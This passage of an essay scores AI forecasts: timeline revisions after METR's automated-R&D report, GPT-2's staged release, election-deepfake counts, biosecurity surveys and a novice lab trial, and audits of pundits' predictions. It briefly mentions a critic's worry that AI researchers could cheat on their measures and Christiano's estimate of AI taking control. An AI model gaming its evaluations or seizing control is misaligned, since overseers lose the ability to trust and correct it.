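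Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It defined this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

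They named METR's report as the single most important reason. They took 80% of the acceleration that METR measured and estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. That was five months ahead of the scenario they had judged too fast in February. AI's effect on the speed of AI research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

It also contradicted their own model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the change may have been under way when they made that forecast, since METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

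By Bayes' rule, raising a claim's probability from 4% to more than 50% requires evidence that is more than 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The published part of METR's evidence is hardly that strong, since the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The authors changed their view partly because they trusted METR's judgment of the unpublished evidence and partly because they decided that the 4% had been a mistake. They suggested several reasons why the model might have failed, but said that the analysis was highly preliminary.

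They got one of their new dates from the old model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of those, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by February 2027. This treats METR's estimate as certain and relies on a small, extreme group of simulations from a model that had just failed. Extending recent trends is a safer guide, and their simpler methods, which do this, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the trend.

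Public evidence alone would have supported a smaller revision. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

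### Responsive or erratic?

Sarma and colleagues praised Kokotajlo for moving his forecast to about 2030, before he reversed the change. The movement test checks whether a forecaster's changes of mind brought matching gains in certainty, and it requires the probability of a fixed event. The best candidate is AGI by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo gave it at least 50% in January 2025, when 2027 was his median year, and about 20% early in 2026. In November 2026 the group's range was 35% to 65%.

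If he is now near the middle of that range, his estimate is back roughly where it started. But a consistent forecaster's estimate can have up to a 62.5% chance of falling from 50% to 20%, and then up to a 40% chance of rising back to 50%. The full sequence can therefore have up to a 25% chance of happening, so one such reversal is not a sign of inconsistency, though several more would be.

The medians are harder to interpret because the group kept changing the event it was forecasting. Its headline dates were first for a superhuman coder, then for an Automated Coder, and then for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A chart that connects those dates shows a shift even if no forecaster changed their mind. It can also understate a real change, as when Lifland's median went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone.

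The reasons for the revisions are better evidence of whether the group overreacted than the size of the revisions. Slower progress in 2025 justified later dates, and METR's shorter doubling time justified earlier ones in April. Other changes rested on a conversation or a first impression of a new model, and these are the most likely to have been overreactions. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) responded to the November updates by asking whether forecasters were really so sensitive to a few points on a graph.

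The later dates forecast in 2025 are also somewhat more credible because they were awkward for a group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. The November revision supports both the scenario's title and the group's call for a pause in AI development, so it needs closer scrutiny, though this does not make it wrong.

The forecast may remain unresolved after the end of 2027. It applies only if governments and companies don't slow development down, so nobody will be able to score it if they do. If they don't, someone will still have to decide whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists. The definition depends on whether a company would prefer AI alone to the best human researchers without AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. Naming a judge and an observable sign, such as research continuing at the same pace while a company's human staff are away, would make the forecast much easier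 to check.

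## AI misuse: forecasts about fake text, elections and biological weapons

A forecast such as *AI 2027* is mainly about what AI will be able to do. Forecasting misuse also requires predicting whether people will use AI to do harm, and whether they will succeed. Forecasters have been wrong about both harm and capabilities. OpenAI in 2019 and many commentators in 2024 expected more harm from AI-made fakes than followed. Most biologists in a 2025 study thought AI was at least five years from passing a laboratory-knowledge test that it passed within months.

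### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue in fluent prose for a page or more, though it sometimes wrote nonsense, such as fires burning under water. AI researchers usually shared their models freely, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the reason as "concerns about malicious applications" and lists four: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

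OpenAI gave no probabilities for the misuses it warned about when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, so nobody can score the warning for accuracy. The same is true of the biologists' 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other groups could build the same model, and hoped only to gain time for discussion.

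Many specialists in language processing said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. Howard (2019) reported these complaints the day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits before each step. The table draws on the announcements, including OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* and *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model with more of them usually writes better.

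| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Four possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and 72% of one group of readers found its articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

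The November finding was weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had not yet published the full model, and other groups had released models that large only since August, so people had had little time to misuse one. Misuse would also have been hard to spot, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in a hundred came from GPT-2, only about 16% of the flagged texts would be GPT-2's.

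OpenAI had better grounds for the release itself. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the full GPT-2 model at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version that was already public. By then, the public could also use larger models from other groups. Releasing the full model therefore added little risk, whether or not the original fear was justified.

The feared wave of fake text did not come in the years after November 2019. Those years were a better test of that fear because anyone could use the full model and there was far more time for misuse to appear.

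### A false alarm that set a precedent

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly far later and with much better systems, and that the effects had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues expected. They had also failed to foresee people churning out low-grade text to make money, which he considered probably the most disruptive use.

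Tetlock's experts often said that only their timing was off, but Clark counts the timing and the severity as errors. He attributes these errors partly to OpenAI's staff asking what an evil version of their own company would do with GPT-2, when few groups had comparable skills. Misuse became common only when the tools became easy for anyone to use. He adds that, apart from a study of fake news articles, the staff had done too few experiments to support their list of misuses.

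Clark suspects that withholding the model backfired by provoking researchers to build copies and prove OpenAI wrong. That is hard to check, since some researchers would have copied an impressive model anyway. His cost figures are a stronger argument against withholding it. By one public estimate, GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and Clark put the cost in 2024 at about $250. No company can keep a technology from the public for long if the cost of reproducing it falls 200-fold in five years.

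Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release had not been particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set an example for later projects. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned whether it warranted the fanfare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, recommended that independent auditors examine models during a staged release and suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

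Although OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, it is still sensible to examine a model before release when nobody knows how dangerous it is. But a false alarm makes later warnings harder to believe.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, supported its decision with concrete findings. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two.

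Anthropic later put the model on general sale with added safeguards. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* concluded that the company had played the media "like a fiddle", and cited GPT-2 as an earlier case of the same tactic. But when Anthropic withheld the model, The Decoder reported that the company planned to release models of this class once it had safeguards ready. The release therefore doesn't show that the warning was insincere or exaggerated. Better evidence would be how often people get around the safeguards and how much damage they then do.

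### Counting fakes in the elections of 2024

As many as two billion people were due to vote in 2024, and many commentators warned that AI fakes would decide the results, though they rarely gave a probability. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence, quotes a prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

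In January 2024 some New Hampshire voters received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and asked them not to vote in the state's primary. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

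Several groups searched for other cases. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every entry in a database kept by *Wired* magazine and published the results in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute). *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes how a New York University team searched advertising archives by hand and asked political consultants for examples. *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* (Carter) reports counts by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Facebook's parent company, Meta, published the company's figures in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024).

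| Source | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight First Amendment Institute | Known uses of AI in elections worldwide | 78, of which 39 were not meant to deceive |
| Brennen and colleagues | Uses of AI in political communication, mainly American | 71 |
| Carter | AI disinformation and deepfakes that went viral | 16 in the UK election, 11 in the EU and French elections |
| Clegg | Misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms | AI content on politics and social topics was under 1% |

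Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. In the United States, misleading material made with ordinary tools was seven times as common as AI-generated material. AI also played little part in spreading two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, one about people eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

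### What the counts could not measure

None of these studies measured votes. A database of examples includes only what somebody noticed, so it misses private messages and fakes good enough to pass as real. The New York University team received very few examples from consultants. Meta and Google label some political ads made with AI, but leave the label out of the data that researchers can download, so the team's assistants had to look through the ads for a small grey line of text.

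Meta's figure depends on which posts fact-checkers chose to rate, and the company had an interest in a reassuring result. In the month before the presidential election, its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of leading American politicians. Precautions may therefore partly explain why AI fakes caused little disruption, though people Meta refused could have tried another tool.

Brennen and colleagues conclude that the data cannot support either the alarm about AI or the claim that it hardly mattered. That seems right for local races, but too cautious about the claim that fakes would swing national elections. If a candidate wins a state by 100,000 votes, fakes would have to make a net 50,000 people switch sides to reverse the result. That is one in forty if the fakes reached two million persuadable voters.

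Ordinary campaigning has a much smaller effect than that. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how people voted in American general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. A fake could still decide a race with a margin of a few hundred votes, and none of the counts rules that out.

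According to TechInformed, the Turing Institute found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections between January 2023 and May 2024, and judged that its effect on specific results had been limited. If fakes had a 5% chance of deciding each election, the chance that they would decide none of the 112 would be only 0.3%. If observers would have noticed only half of such cases, the chance that they would notice none would still be about 6%. A forecaster who started at 5% should therefore have lowered her estimate considerably.

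### The midterms of 2026

AI has become far more common in campaigns since then. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, found that people used it in the 2025 elections for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation. Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political ads worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The total for the 2024 cycle was $50,000. The project said its 2026 figure was almost certainly too low.

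The forecast that campaigns would use AI on a large scale was therefore about two years early, and anyone who concluded from 2024 that such material would stay rare was also wrong. The amount spent on these ads is still less than 1% of the $15 billion that Americans spent on the 2024 elections, and an ad can use AI without deceiving anyone. But some of the ads showed events that never happened, such as a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

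Kapoor and Narayanan argued that better tools would not make fakes much more persuasive, because people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe. They also argued that producing a false story is easier than getting it to an audience. They did not predict that fakes would stay rare. The midterm figures measure how much AI advertising there was, not whether it changed any votes, so they can't be used to test the claim about persuasion.

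In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which gives evidence about how hard it is for influence campaigns to find an audience. It describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized news outlets.

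OpenAI found that campaigns that got stories into established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since AI could supply the text but the operators still needed a real outlet to carry it. But the evidence covers only campaigns that OpenAI caught, and more successful ones may have escaped notice.

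Fakes can also do harm without changing a vote. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt genuine material. Voters who ask a chatbot whether something is real may not get a reliable answer. In tests between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

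The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore justifies much higher estimates of how much fake material voters will see, but it gives much less reason to raise the estimated chance that fakes will decide a national election.

### A biology test that AI passed early

Forecasts about biological weapons contain an error in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

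The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to solve problems that arise in experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team.

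The two risk estimates show how surprising this should have been. A fivefold rise can have at most a one-in-five chance, so an expert who held both estimates must have thought it at most 20% likely that AI would match the virologists in time. (This is only a rough check, because it combines two medians.)

Taken literally, the conditional forecast means that the median expert's estimate should now be 1.5%. An expert could reasonably choose a lower figure. If she expected this result in 2032, she may have imagined it arriving with other advances, such as AI that could guide a beginner through practical work. If the test was easier for AI than she thought, passing it is weaker evidence of danger than she assumed. But she should then say so and publish a new conditional estimate, because going back to 0.3% without an explanation would be evasive.

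Respondents to the AI Digest survey also underestimated AI in biology, although their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. The respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models.

| OpenAI's risk category | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
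| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average score of 0.26 is about what a forecaster would get by saying 50% each time. Epoch AI found that many respondents to the biological question argued that AI would struggle to devise a truly new kind of threat, and they may well have been right. But under the rules, AI would also get a high rating if it gave meaningfully better help to people with only basic training, and respondents did not expect that. Some also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

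A rating is a company's judgment under its own rules, and a cautious company may raise it before anyone has proved the danger is real. The higher rating settled the survey question but did not show how much a beginner with AI could achieve in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Reuel, Casper and colleagues argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that a claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound explanation of how AI would increase the danger and a robust test of that explanation. Clark had made a similar point about the missing experiments on GPT-2.

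In mid-2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, ran such a test. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, either with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare forecasts by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

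| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI did well on the written test much sooner than specialists had expected, but it helped beginners far less than they had expected. The two results are compatible because good advice is only part of what a beginner needs. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

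With about 76 people in each group, the percentages correspond to five successes without AI and four with it. These counts are enough to reject the forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 20 successes, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit. If AI had raised the true success rate to 10%, the chance of four or fewer successes would still have been about one in ten.

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction was reasonable because their definition also covered laboratory accidents, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about accidents or skilled attackers.

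The trial also tested only the models of summer 2025. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Panels that expected similarly slow progress on benchmarks were soon proved wrong, but the first trial gives some reason to think that practical skill will improve more slowly than benchmark scores.

### Crossed thresholds and actual harm

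When AI passes a test, an assessor should revise only the part of the risk that the test bears on. Suppose she puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic outbreak at 0.3%, with 0.2% from accidents and 0.1% from deliberate attacks. She then concludes from a test that AI makes an attacker three times as likely to succeed. If the number of attempts stays the same, the risk from attacks rises to 0.3% and the total to 0.5%, not the 0.9% she would get by tripling the whole estimate.

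Years without an outbreak are very weak evidence about a small yearly risk. Someone who thinks a yearly risk of 1.5% and one of 0.3% are equally likely should still give the higher figure a 47% probability after ten years without an outbreak. A single outbreak would then raise that probability to more than 80%, but investigators would still have to find out whether AI had played any part. Evidence about election fakes builds up faster, because dozens of countries vote every year and each election without harm counts.

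Safeguards make years without an epidemic even harder to interpret. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With stronger protections on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, that will be little evidence either that the safeguards worked or that the experts overestimated the risk.

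Another trial could change estimates sooner. The forecasters in the Active Site study have said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk, from a median of 0.3% to 0.7%, if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

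## Commentators and company leaders: who corrected their AI predictions

Commentators and company leaders choose their own predictions and seldom have to return to them, whereas survey panels answer questions that someone else has written, and the organisers publish the scores. To compare commentators and leaders fairly, we can ask the same four questions about each prediction: whether events could have proved it wrong by some date, whether anyone checked it, who checked it, and whether the person who made it said anything different afterwards.

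### Dan Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter that describes AI as a bubble. In 2026, the programmer Dan Luu examined Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu had seen a list of Zitron's failed predictions on a Reddit forum for people who want faster AI progress, but couldn't tell whether its author had picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list that favoured neither right nor wrong predictions, read or skimmed the posts they came from, and dropped any predictions that couldn't be proven wrong.

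According to the Reddit list, Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. The original posts show that he had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gave him no credit for this, since a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

Luu examines in detail claims that Zitron made in a November 2024 talk. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms, such as Google and Microsoft, were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow.

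| Company | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Operating profit growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% | 30% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% | 19% |

Zitron set no date for Meta's death, so he could still say it is coming. But his claim that these companies didn't know how to grow was about the present, and it was false. Meta's profit growth has slowed from 48% in 2024 to 10% in early 2026, which might support a complaint about its spending but isn't evidence that the company is dying.

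Zitron's reasoning was also weak. He relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He also blamed one executive for ruining Google's search engine. Luu, who used to work at Google, agrees that search has serious problems, but he points out that making advertisements look more like search results brings in more money, so it would not leave Google desperate for growth.

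Luu concludes that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything". Zitron said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also said Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion.

Zitron stated many of these predictions as near-certainties, so even a few misses count heavily against him. An average score could hide this. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and all ten fail. His Brier score is 0.98, almost the worst possible. If he adds 90 predictions that could hardly fail, such as that a loss-making company will need more money, and gives each 99.9%, his average falls to 0.10. He now looks skilful although his bold predictions are no better, so Luu was right to leave out the easy ones.

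The audit has weaknesses. Luu scored the predictions by himself and plainly has a low opinion of Zitron, though that opinion doesn't affect figures such as Google's user numbers and Meta's revenue. He expects the post still contains errors, because reading many bad arguments in a row makes him careless. One reader showed him that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about an earlier model, and he changed it. A second scorer who finds Zitron persuasive would be a better safeguard than the two AI models Luu asked to check his facts.

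### How Zitron and his readers responded

Zitron has changed how he makes predictions more than what he predicts. He wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", but that he stood by his prediction. Luu found that most of Zitron's later forecasts, from about the end of 2025, either can't be proved wrong or haven't reached their deadlines. Dropping dates can be honest if a forecaster has learned that he can't time events, but he should then also be less confident in his forecasts.

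When *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his wrong predictions, he said he had learned a lot in the two years since. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a blog post about the audit, criticises the magazine for asking only one question on the subject. In the same interview, Zitron predicted that language models would "probably" be a $30-billion-a-year industry without "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion between them in July, but that doesn't refute him, because his prediction was about an industry without that financing, which nobody can observe.

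Some of his readers deny that he ever said AI would stop improving. Others offer the familiar defence that he is "just early". That defence can work for a prediction that a company will fail, but not for his January 2026 statement that models were basically the same as a year before, because that was a claim about the past.

Zitron has been right about some things. Even Luu supports his complaint about the quality of Google's search results, and Zitron has conceded that models improved somewhat in 2026. Some of the companies he attacks may yet lose much of their value. If they do, he will deserve credit for predicting it, but not for claiming that the technology had stalled.

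To see how long someone can keep defending a failed position, Luu looked up Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in 1968 predicted mass famine. In 1971 Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. When asked about this later, he said that predictions go wrong, but that England was having "all kinds of problems". An even-money bet is a 50% forecast, so losing one gives a Brier score of only 0.25. His explanation hurt him more than the wrong prediction did, because every country has problems. In 2015 he said that his language would now be "even more apocalyptic".

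### Gary Marcus on AI and mathematics

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted that AI would make great progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd. The forecast came true 14 months after Schmidt made it, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs of 2026.

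Marcus gave no probability, but "pure fantasy" implies a very low one. If he meant 1%, his logarithmic score is 4.6 (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. He would have had much less to explain if he had said only that the forecast was unlikely, or that Schmidt had given poor reasons for it.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI has begun to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful new questions or opening new fields. This is a serious point in the sceptics' favour, and it matters for deciding what mathematicians will do next. But it would excuse Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast only if Marcus had made the same distinction in 2025.

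Other predictions by Marcus have held up better. He says events have confirmed his December 2022 warnings about mass-produced AI misinformation and deaths linked to chatbots. He and a colleague also warned that AI would produce close copies of other people's work, and he reports that Disney drew on their research in a lawsuit.

He graded these predictions himself, and the first needs a qualification. AI-made fakes have multiplied, but nobody has shown that they swung a national election. Still, his record on harms looks better than his record on abilities. A forecaster can easily be right about harms and wrong about abilities, since a chatbot doesn't have to be very capable to give a vulnerable person bad advice.

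### Dario Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that the world was three to six months from a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in 12 months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first deadline was September 2025 and the second was March 2026.

He didn't say whose code he meant. That spring, Google's chief executive said that AI produced more than 30% of the company's new code, and Microsoft's chief executive put the figure at 20% to 30% for his company. Programmers elsewhere were unlikely to reach 90% by September. AI Forecast Ledger marks the claim as missed, which is correct if "the code" means code in general.

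In October 2025 Amodei said that his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. This may well have been accurate, but it was a narrower claim than the one he had made in March. A better answer would have been that the forecast was right for his own company and wrong for most others. Hinton also narrowed his claim after the fact when he said that he had been talking only about reading images.

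AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though there is no reliable worldwide count. Even where the 90% figure is accurate, it is weaker evidence than it seems of who does the work. A programmer who describes what she wants and accepts a hundred lines of AI-written code has still decided what to build. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If both of the company's statements are right, Claude was writing nearly all the code months before it led even 1% of the research.

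Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. By that rule, Amodei's range of three to six months would become three to 18 months, ending in September 2026.

The rule fits a period when AI progressed unusually fast. It would have failed badly for the car companies of 2016, some of which never delivered. The same multiple also matters more for longer promises, because when work takes three times as long as planned, a six-month promise is a year late and a five-year promise is ten years late.

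### Benjamin Todd grades himself

Todd applied the same scrutiny to his own forecasts in October 2026. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. By his own count, about three of the informal figures in that article were on track and three or four were too slow. He had also made formal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Besides the FrontierMath score that he put far too low, his article covers these:

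| Forecast | Todd's estimate | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025, by his count |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track |
| Work tasks done with AI's help by 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025, so still possible |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion a year | Perhaps too high |
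| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 | 7% chance | Solved in September 2026 |

He calls the last estimate, which has a Brier score of 0.86, "woefully off". He traces his misses mainly to the two reasoning errors that the panels probably shared: choosing a value between an old trend and a faster new one, and treating a steep curve as a straight line. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. His claim is plausible, but it rests on a handful of forecasts, several of which have not yet been resolved.

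Few commentators publish corrections this specific, and the detail lets readers see which habit to avoid. But the admission was easy for Todd to make. His critics had accused him of expecting too much from AI, so admitting that he expected too little also implies that they were further off than he was. His inclusion of the revenue forecast is better evidence that he is willing to admit mistakes, because it is the only forecast that may have been too optimistic.

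### The revisions of November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast about AI, had more to correct. For a year and a half he had argued that language models' inability to learn on the job would limit their usefulness. In an earlier essay, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, that they were "5/10" at such tasks, and that the experience had led him to move his forecasts later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still called himself "moderately bearish in the short term".

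On 13 November 2026 he announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He cited METR's report on Anthropic, a sevenfold rise over the summer in daily spending on AI agents by the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers, and above all the results in mathematics.

He argues that AI has become very good at problems whose answers are easy to check. Such problems are only part of mathematics, since mathematicians also want new concepts, but they make up most of AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better, and it can measure that. An AI that still can't learn like a person could therefore do the research that produces one that can.

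Eleven days later, Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). (Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which in turn builds still better AI.) One critic had objected that the hard part of research is choosing measures that the AI can't cheat on. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also cited a study he had helped fund, which found that better training data explained more of the progress from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers produce without expertise in other fields.

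This doesn't fully answer the objection, because researchers chose those measures after years of finding out which ones mattered. But Patel's revision is a good one, because he kept the part of his old view that still seemed right, that today's models can't replace most office workers, and named the new premise that changed his conclusion. The main thing he left out is a probability.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave probabilities in an interview published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of AI taking control in that time at closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, so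 mainly the timing has changed.

If superintelligence has not arrived by November 2027, Christiano's one-in-three forecast will have a good Brier score of 0.11, but the result will neither refute him nor prove him right. Someone who now finds his forecast and a rival's one-in-twenty forecast equally credible should then be only 59% confident in the rival's. Critics who mock him and admirers who say he was merely early will both be reading too much into one result.

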